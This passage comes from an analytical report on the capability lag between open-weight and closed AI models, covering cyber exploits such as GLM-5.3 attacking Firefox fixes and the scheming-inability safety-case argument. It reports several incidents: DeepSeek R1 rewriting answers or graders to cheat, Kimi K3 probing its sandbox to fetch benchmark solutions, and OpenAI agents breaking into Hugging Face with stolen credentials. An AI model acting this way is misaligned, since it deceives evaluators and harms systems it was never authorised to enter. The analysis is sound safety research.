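By October, reports had described GLM-5.3 both as roughly as capable as Mythos and as more than half a year behind closed models. The second description comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index of cyber capabilities, and that its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

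The conflict becomes smaller once each comparison has a model and a date attached:

| Comparison | Closed models used | What it measures | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai on CyberGym | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Finding known flaws | 2½ months, or more if an earlier closed model did as well |
| CAISI | Leading US models | Cyber capabilities | 4 months |
| Anthropic's exploit test | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Building exploits | Just under 5 months |
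| Epoch AI's Cyber ECI | Best closed models over time | Cyber capabilities in general | 6–7 months |
| Irregular's scenarios | GPT-5.2, December 2025, and later models | Attacks with many stages | Up to 8 or 9 months |

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, while Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, a different model. Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, but on exploits GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview and far behind Mythos 5.

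Mythos Preview was also nearly five months old when GLM-5.3's weights came out, so an open-weight model that exactly matched it would still have been nearly five months behind. Most of Epoch's estimated lag of six to seven months is therefore compatible with the description "Mythos-like". The rest is a real disagreement, because Epoch's estimate, counted back from late August, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of late January or February, the period of GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, before Mythos Preview existed.

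The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3's abilities are uneven. A broad index includes tasks on which the model is weaker, while Anthropic's test covers only its greatest strength. Irregular's result fits this explanation, because the firm saw GLM-5.3 continuing a progression that began among closed models with GPT-5.2. The method of measurement also matters. In July, the British and American institutes had already found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, and Epoch's index now places GLM-5.3, a much stronger model, at roughly the same level.

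Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because it could develop exploits, so the lag on exploits, just under five months, is the relevant one for that decision. For attacks on whole networks, one of the longer figures is more relevant. GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than Anthropic's researchers had expected. In late May, they had forecast that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027.

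### Six Firefox releases

Results from benchmarks that use known flaws and omit browser protections may not carry over to real software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on current versions of Firefox, which has about 200 million users.

The researchers relied on the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing the code for a security fix and users receiving it. In the meantime, anyone can read the new code and work out the flaw in the old version. For each Firefox release, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the release date. To succeed, the model had to produce a web page that would read a file from any visitor's computer without a further click.

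GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work. The attacks on the most recent versions also used a previously unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in its 27 October release.

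Memorization can't explain this result, because Mozilla wrote the fixes after Z.ai had finished training the model. The exploits in this experiment also got past protections that ExploitBench leaves out. But the six versions came out within six weeks of each other and share most of their code, so six successes out of six are closer to repeated success on one target than to success on six separate targets.

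The same approach failed on Google Chrome, even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on it. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does show that being able to exploit Chrome's JavaScript engine in isolation is different from being able to break into Chrome.

The price is close to the budget of the least skilled attacker in the illustrative cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues, a technical non-expert with up to $1,000 and several weeks. By that measure, such an attacker could now afford an attack on Firefox. But Epoch's whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. An amateur starting from nothing would have to do some of this work too, or find somebody who had shared it.

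### Black October

In October 2026, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities, including ones in GitLab and one called PHP2Shell, that people began to call the month "Black October". At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident. GLM-5.3's weights had come out about two months earlier, but the timing alone does not show that the model was responsible.

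There is little evidence for this. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees Black October as the point when the cyber risks of AI models in general started to materialise. Disclosures also differ from attacks, since a disclosure usually means that somebody found a flaw and told the people who could fix it. Closed models had been used for this on a large scale. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Z.ai says that its GLM models have been used to find over 2,400, so open-weight models may have contributed to the wave, but possibly because defenders were using them.

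As of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco. Attackers have reportedly used other open systems. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But this was before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and open-source agent software can run on a closed model. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions attackers who installed an open-weight model on hijacked cloud servers.

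This absence of cases is weaker evidence than it would be for a closed model. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines leaves no record with Z.ai, and an exploit doesn't include the name of the model that wrote it. Investigators might never connect an attack with an open-weight model unless they seized the attacker's servers.

### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, made the most direct argument that the fears were exaggerated. In early October, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos and that little had visibly changed in the month since its release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself with open weights in April. He expected that there would have been more incidents, but that risk would have accelerated rather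 than jumped suddenly. He thought the predictions of disaster were about to be proved wrong.

He returned to the question on 30 October, after the wave of disclosures. He largely stood by the argument but said he was nervous about it and was not an expert in cybersecurity. He now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software. He also thought he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe. He added that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since whoever has the Firefox exploit must still get people to visit the page.

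Lambert is right that the most alarming predictions had not come true by the end of October. But GLM-5.3's release in August is a poor test of what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had been public from April. By August, defenders had used Mythos Preview for nearly five months and had found thousands of flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first. With public weights, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are therefore at least as consistent with the view that withholding Mythos Preview helped as with the view that it was unnecessary. Two months is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to notice.

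### What defenders gain

Lambert sees open models as providing balance, and Z.ai made a similar case when it announced GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software may go without the best tools for finding flaws if a few companies decide who gets them. Z.ai also launched a programme to scan open-source projects for bugs and give their maintainers access to its models. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's capabilities can help defenders.

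The best example involves GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. A defender analysing an attack often needs to ask a model for the same things as an attacker, so safeguards that can't distinguish the two also hinder defenders.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the opposite view three days after Z.ai's announcement, warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic, and its own agents had caused the Hugging Face breach.

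The Firefox experiment complicates the argument for defenders because every fix they publish shows attackers where the flaw was. Finding flaws faster therefore creates more openings until users receive the updates. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them quickly. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Software that updates itself can adapt more easily than hospital equipment or factory systems that people patch once a year. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it.

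### The next level

Closed models kept improving while GLM-5.3 approached the capabilities of April's closed models. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capability, the level above High.

That doubt marks the start of the lag for a new, higher capability level. GLM-5.3 is unlikely to have reached this level, since it completed three of 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, and early benchmarks suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at developing exploits. If the lag is four to seven months, as AISI estimated for earlier levels, an open-weight model that raises the same doubt would appear between December 2026 and March 2027.

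## 2025 to 2026: open models and the ability to act autonomously

In biology and cybersecurity, developers worry mainly about people misusing a model. They also worry that an AI system could cause harm by itself because training gave it unintended goals. The inability argument against this second risk is that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals, if it can't carry out long tasks, doesn't understand its own situation or can't act covertly. The DeepSeek and Moonshot AI models that METR tested in 2025 were three to eight months behind closed models at long tasks. Public results for the open-weight models of 2026 are much more limited.

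### The inability argument about scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk from scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend, into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

An inability argument is meant to show that the first or the last factor is small. Balesni and colleagues don't think a safety case can rest mainly on the middle factor, because researchers don't agree on how to show that a model has good goals.

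"Scheming inability" is the claim that the first factor is small. To test it, evaluators give a model a goal and a strong incentive to scheme. They then check whether it can work out that someone with opposing goals oversees it and respond by temporarily playing along, evading the oversight or trying to change the overseer's goals. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming relies on similar abilities, stealth and situational awareness.

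"Harm inability" is the claim that the last factor is small, meaning that a scheming model could not do enough damage even if nobody tried to stop it. The relevant tests cover hacking, weapons development, autonomous replication, persuasion and the sabotage of AI research. Most routes to a catastrophe take many steps, so a model's ability to complete long tasks also matters.

A model's inability to scheme is hard to rely on once its weights are public. A closed developer may tolerate a model that can scheme only by writing out its plans in plain language, since a monitor can read them, but someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't have to monitor it. Balesni and colleagues also point out that a person could fine-tune a model to carry out a harmful plan it could never have devised itself. Earlier researchers, for example, had trained a "sleeper agent" that inserted vulnerabilities into code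 under certain conditions. A developer can answer that it kept its training data secure, that its controls would catch the behaviour, or that the model couldn't cause harm even after such fine-tuning, but only the last answer still works after an open release.

That answer is a claim of harm inability, and the developer has to make it for every possible use. Balesni and colleagues allow the developer of a closed model to make a narrower claim. For example, a superhumanly persuasive model may be harmless if it only sorts documents into categories and has no space to write out its reasoning. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict users to that setting.

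### Measuring long tasks

METR measures how difficult a task an AI agent can complete by how long the same task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which it predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which we can write as

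p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / t₅₀)^b),

where t is the time a human expert needs, t₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, not by how long a model can keep running. Product descriptions like those in *The Batch* can therefore mislead. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, for example, describes a Moonshot model designed for coding sessions that last for days, but a model can spend days on something a person would finish in an hour.

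In June 2025, METR published results for six open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks. The table compares each one with the closed model whose horizon was closest:

| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon in minutes, with interval | Closest closed model | Difference in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | GPT-4 (5.4), March 2023 | 15 months |
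| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 (2.2–10.8) | GPT-4 (5.4), March 2023 | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18.5 (8.8–34.7) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18.2), June 2024 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 26.9 (13.7–50.6) | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.0), October 2024 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23.1 (11.0–41.8) | o1-preview (22.1), September 2024 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31.2 (13.0–63.9) | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.0), October 2024 | 7 months |

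METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous capabilities as the best models of late 2024. By mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 92 minutes, three times that of DeepSeek's R1-0528.

METR added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to its time-horizon measurements in November 2025. A reader commenting on *how far behind are open models* gives the model's horizon as 58 minutes. That is about the same as the 54 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a little over eight months earlier. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes.

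The wide intervals make these lags very approximate. If R1-0528's true horizon were 13 minutes, the first closed model in METR's data to reach that level would be the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 11 months earlier. If it were 64 minutes, the first would be o3 and o4-mini, released only six weeks earlier. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the models attempted similar tasks and some of the error affects them equally. But the data are too imprecise to reliably distinguish a lag of three months from one of eight.

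### How much a short horizon rules out

A model with a 31-minute horizon can still complete some longer tasks. METR also estimated that R1-0528 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.8 minutes. The two figures give b ≈ 0.65, and the curve then predicts about a 14% chance of completing an eight-hour task. This is a long extrapolation, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Still, a 14% chance is too high to support an argument that the model can't do such a task, especially when anyone can run thousands of copies.

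louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, a forum post based on METR's data, argues that Chinese models can match the best Western ones simply by trying twice, and still cost less. If a model solves a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it solves the task at least once in n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Repeated attempts help only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed ones half the time, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to about 58%. The formula would give 75% if the model had a 50% chance of solving each task. A scheming model also might not get a second attempt, because failing the first could expose it.

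METR may have underestimated the open models. It spent roughly one workday per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and it thought better scaffolding might bring out much more capability. Its setup also can't reliably detect sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues suggest countering sandbagging by fine-tuning a model on examples of the best possible performance, or by looking for a larger model that does suspiciously worse than a smaller one. Fine-tuning is easier with open weights, since outside evaluators don't need the developer's permission.

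### Kimi K3 leaves its test environment

METR also caught some of the models cheating. R1-0528 made 15 attempts to cheat in its 1,048 runs, usually by writing the expected answers into its code or altering the program that graded it. METR gave these runs a score of zero.

On 6 August 2026, the American start-up Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a cybersecurity test environment, according to *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). According to Frontier's account, quoted in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), the sandbox blocked most of the internet but not GitHub, where the benchmark's developers had published the solutions. K3 checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the benchmark and read the answer.

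Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, a testing toolkit from the UK's AISI. 衡宇 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* that AISI said the tester had caused the problem and that users have to configure Inspect for their own needs. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings.

K3 did not attack anyone, but it didn't need to, because the test answers it was looking for were public. Its behavior is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if they hadn't been. OpenAI's models were also looking for test answers when they used stolen credentials and software vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

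Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed missing guardrails and called K3 "a very good hacking model". The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) notes that the American models in the other escapes were unreleased or had deliberately weakened safeguards, whereas anyone could download K3. That difference in exposure is real, but the incident involved no hacking, so Singer's description would need support from K3's results on other tests.

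The incident is better evidence of situational awareness than of scheming. K3 examined its surroundings, found a gap in the barrier and used it without being told to. This doesn't show that K3 was scheming. The test rewarded a correct answer, the model took the easiest route to one, and Frontier's account doesn't describe any attempt to hide this. But anyone who argues that K3 can't scheme because it doesn't notice such opportunities would have to explain this case.

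Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. Counting a copied answer as a success exaggerates the model's ability, but if evaluators change the score to zero, they may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Underestimation is the dangerous mistake for an inability argument, though it can't have changed R1-0528's result much, since there were only 15 cheating attempts in 1,048 runs.

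### The tests that newer open models have not taken

Between late November 2025 and 8 May 2026, METR added eight closed models to its public list of time horizons, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Mythos Preview, but no open-weight models. METR had also moved to a larger set of tasks, and louismegatron found no Chinese model in the new data. So there were no published time horizons for open-weight models that could be compared with those of the leading closed models of early 2026.

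A missing result would be evidence of inability only if METR tended to skip models because they were weak, but the reasons it gives are practical. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. For an open-weight model, METR must also find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, because many of the tasks are private, doesn't keep the data. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May the list also lacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody would conclude that those models couldn't carry out long tasks.

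The closest available evidence of Kimi K3's ability to act autonomously is a simulated network attack that it completed once in AISI's tests. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, which is long even by the standards of the best closed models, since METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours. But success at one kind of task doesn't show that K3 could sabotage research or keep itself running on stolen servers.

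Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed models (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). If he is right, open models will probably do worse on unfamiliar long tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long attack than on short tasks, which fits this view but could also reflect how AISI set up the model.

Companies also set thresholds for autonomy and AI research, but o3-mini's Medium rating for autonomy was too low to trigger stronger safeguards at OpenAI. The evidence on open models' ability to do AI research is old. According to an automated summary of METR's reports, published on PulseAugur, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as Claude 3 Opus on AI research tasks, and R1 about as well as GPT-4o. If the summary is accurate, the two DeepSeek models were eight to ten months behind on these tasks, a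 longer lag than they had on time horizons.

These results are too old to support an inability argument for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, and a lack of testing can't support one either.

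## Whether the lag has shrunk, and what sets its length

When nobody has directly tested the newest open-weight models for a dangerous capability, people often rely on estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in general. Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026 range from about two to ten months. Some of that spread reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from the choice of tests and of which closed model to measure the lag from.

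### The estimates

Epoch AI has published two estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. CAISI evaluates individual models and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The analysis of 17 benchmarks that found the smallest gap around the release of R1 also separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers shouldn't be able to see in advance. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) uses 18 benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses the same firm's Progress Index to compare models from different years on one scale.

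| Source | Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average on the ECI since January 2023 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them held out | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Daily average on the ECI since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | How long each score stayed out of open models' reach | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
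| Dborin | June 2026 | Average over 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on nine benchmarks, one of them private | 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, not open models with closed ones. In the spring and summer of 2026 this made little difference, because the best open models were Chinese and the best closed models were American.

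### From scores to months

To produce any of these figures, the analyst puts all the models on one scale and plots the closed frontier, which is the highest score that any closed model had reached by each date. The analyst then finds when the closed frontier first reached the open model's score and counts the time since then.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. That was higher than GPT-5's score of 150.0 in August 2025 but lower than the 153.5 that Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro was five months old when K2.6 was released, so K2.6's lag was at least five months.

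Epoch AI allows for uncertainty in the scores by resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating the index each time. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. This rule gives an average lag of four months, compared with six if the open model must have the higher score outright. Under the 5% rule, noisier data make it easier for an open model to count as having caught up.

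The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. On 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka found it level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open model. An average over every day, like Epoch's from May, includes these waiting periods, so it is longer than figures taken only on release days.

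Defensible estimates of the lag can differ widely, even for a single model such as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch's researchers found in 2024 that Meta's model had matched the first GPT-4 after 16 months. Raschka puts it 71 days behind at its release, counting from the release of GPT-4o. On the ECI, Epoch AI rated it on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so by that measure there was no gap for several weeks in the summer of 2024. The 16-month figure is how long GPT-4's level stayed out of reach, while the 71-day figure is the lag at the highest level that Llama reached. Both can be right, because the lag is defined as a function of capability, L(*c*), and they use different values of *c*.

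The analysis of 17 benchmarks sets thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each one to when an open model does. An open model can cross several thresholds on the same day, some that a closed model first crossed two months earlier and others ten months earlier. The analysis counts all of these lags except duplicates and doubtful cases. Counting this way produces longer lags than comparing top scores would, but it can't explain the difference in lag between private and public tests, since the method is the same for both.

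### DeepSeek V4 at two months, five months and eight

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. In its technical report, DeepSeek conceded that the model "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months" (quoted in Council on Foreign Relations, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). A week after the release, CAISI put the lag at about eight months. CAISI also noted that DeepSeek's reported benchmark scores, taken at face value, would put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

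CAISI's scores show where V4 kept up and where it didn't:

| Benchmark | What it measures | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public) | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | Fixing real software problems | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
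| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, but it was 16 and 17 points behind on the two tests whose questions are not public. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and some of its questions may end up in the training data. Epoch AI likewise thinks open models do worse on private tests because their developers work harder at raising public scores, which is one reason its own estimate of the lag may be too short.

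Secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because V4 was also 14 points behind on the capture-the-flag challenges, which are public. Those challenges and PortBench require a model to work through a long task with tools, while the mathematics and science tests mostly require just an answer. CAISI had found the same pattern when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Kimi scored 93% on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 92%, but only 40% on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 74% and the older Opus 4 scored 47%. An evaluator who gives more weight to agentic tasks will therefore find a longer lag, even if every test is public.

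The choice of reference model can add more than three months to the estimated lag, even when people agree about capability. DeepSeek compared V4 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were between four and just over five months old. CAISI compared it with GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have practically the same ECI score, at 150.0 and 149.9. A model that matched both could be called five months behind Opus 4.5 or eight and a half months behind GPT-5. The lag runs from the first closed model to reach a given level, so eight and a half months would be the right figure for that model.

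Random error matters much less than these choices. CAISI scored V4 at 800, with a margin of error of 28 points, and Opus 4.6 at 999, so Opus 4.6 has about a 76% chance of solving a task that V4 has an even chance of solving. GPT-5.5, released the day before V4, scored 1,260. If GPT-5 was at roughly 800, the best American models had gained about 54 points a month since August 2025, and V4's margin of error equals only about two weeks of progress at that rate.

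### Objections to CAISI's estimate

CAISI's eight-month figure depends on a few hard tests. All four models CAISI compared scored at least 90% on each of the three mathematics tests, so those tests do little to distinguish them. Most of V4's deficit comes from PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the capture-the-flag challenges, and CAISI estimated V4's capture-the-flag result from a subset of the challenges.

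All the models also used the same simple scaffold and limited budgets, such as one million weighted tokens on PortBench. This makes the comparison consistent but doesn't show the most each model can do, and it may lower the score of a model that needs more attempts or different settings. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, but that test is multiple-choice, so the check might miss the kind of problem that ruined the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3.

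Some readers may also suspect a political motive. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and when it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4's results, and it reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

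The evidence that fits CAISI's general picture least well comes from another set of private tests. The security researcher Noah Lebovic ran models on ten hacking scenarios based on undisclosed flaws, including an account takeover at a major American bank. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6. Qwen 3.6 Plus, another Chinese model, also regularly did better, although Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.1. Since GLM-5.1 came out two months after Opus 4.6, this would put the lag on these tasks at about two months or less. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the result shows that the lag isn't always longer on private tests.

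The private scores in the analysis of 17 benchmarks have a different weakness, in that they may overstate the lag. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI's access to some of the private mathematics questions may also have raised the closed models' scores. A reasonable reading of all these estimates is that the best open models were four to eight months behind in the first half of 2026, nearer four on familiar problems with checkable answers and nearer eight on unfamiliar or long tasks.

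### Is the lag shrinking?

The lag has shrunk in one clear sense since 2023 and early 2024. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and Epoch AI credits DeepSeek-V2 with doing so after about 14 months. By 2026, even the private tests in the 17-benchmark analysis showed a lag of eight to ten months. But short lags are not new, since Llama 3.1 briefly matched the closed frontier in 2024.

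A single index can exaggerate the trend. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Dborin found that the lag had shrunk steadily since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Across all 18 benchmarks, though, Dborin found that the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the overall improvement came from coding.

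The forecast for the main index was nearly right. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53. But by 3 December stronger closed models had come out, and K3.1 Pro was three months behind by Raschka's measure.

The evidence doesn't show the lag shrinking after R1, at least until the spring of 2026. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap had been growing since January 2025 on both public and private tests, which share no benchmarks. Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI's chart of American and Chinese models shows the gap widening over time. Epoch's estimate also rose, from three months to four, but the increase is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate, and the two estimates cover very different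 periods.

Later results suggest that the lag stopped growing. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 to six for GLM-5.2, released less than two months later. Raschka gives lags of 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, but these are three selected releases on one index. The next major open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. These results show that open models were not steadily falling behind in late 2026, but they don't establish that the lag will keep getting shorter.

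It is also unclear how close R1 came to closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no fixed set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years, because each benchmark reflects the tasks models were attempting when it was designed. They claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. If the benchmarks of early 2025 overstated R1's capabilities, the lag was longer then than it seemed, and it grew less afterwards than the benchmarks suggest.

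In cybersecurity the lag has probably shrunk. On narrow tasks, AISI measured a lag of four to five months in 2026, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. CAISI's older results fit this. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking completed 51% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, while Opus 4, already five and a half months old, completed 67%, so the lag on that test was more than five and a half months. By June 2026, CAISI considered GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of a model four months older. Barry reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, but that figure comes from a different index, so it can't be used to determine whether the lag grew again after the summer.

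### Distillation from closed models

Open developers can shorten the lag by training on a closed model's answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have accused Chinese developers of breaking their rules by doing this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic and OpenAI alleged that more than 24,000 fake accounts had over 16 million interactions with Claude. The Council's article attributes all of this to DeepSeek, although the total may cover several companies. On 23 April 2026, the day before V4's release, the White House formally accused organisations, most of them Chinese, of doing this on an industrial scale.

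If the figure of 16 million is right, it is a lot of training material, since DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. But R1 was DeepSeek's own model, and the smaller models were much weaker than R1, so we can't infer from their gains how much a model already near the frontier gains from Claude's answers.

The White House memorandum played down the gain, saying that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and seem comparable only on select benchmarks. V4's results fit this description, since it matched Opus 4.6 on public tests of mathematics and science but not on private ones. But GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat that model on Lebovic's private hacking scenarios. Either distillation contributed less to GLM-5.1 than its accusers think, or its developers added a good deal through other training. Lebovic takes the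 second view and concludes that a distilled model can outperform the original in some fields.

Catching up in exploit development probably did not require copying the leading model's answers, though copying may have helped with the underlying general coding skill. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, so outsiders had little opportunity to copy its answers. Yet in just under five months, GLM-5.3 came close to it at building exploits. Z.ai could have learned from other closed models, such as GPT-5.5, but their safeguards were meant to block requests to build exploits.

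In the Council's article, Jessica Brandt proposes sanctions on firms that engage in distillation, and more sharing of threat intelligence with the American companies those firms target. Such measures would lengthen the lag most for abilities that developers mainly copy from other models. They would lengthen it much less for tasks whose answers a computer can check, because a model can learn those from its own successful attempts.

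### Post-training and published methods

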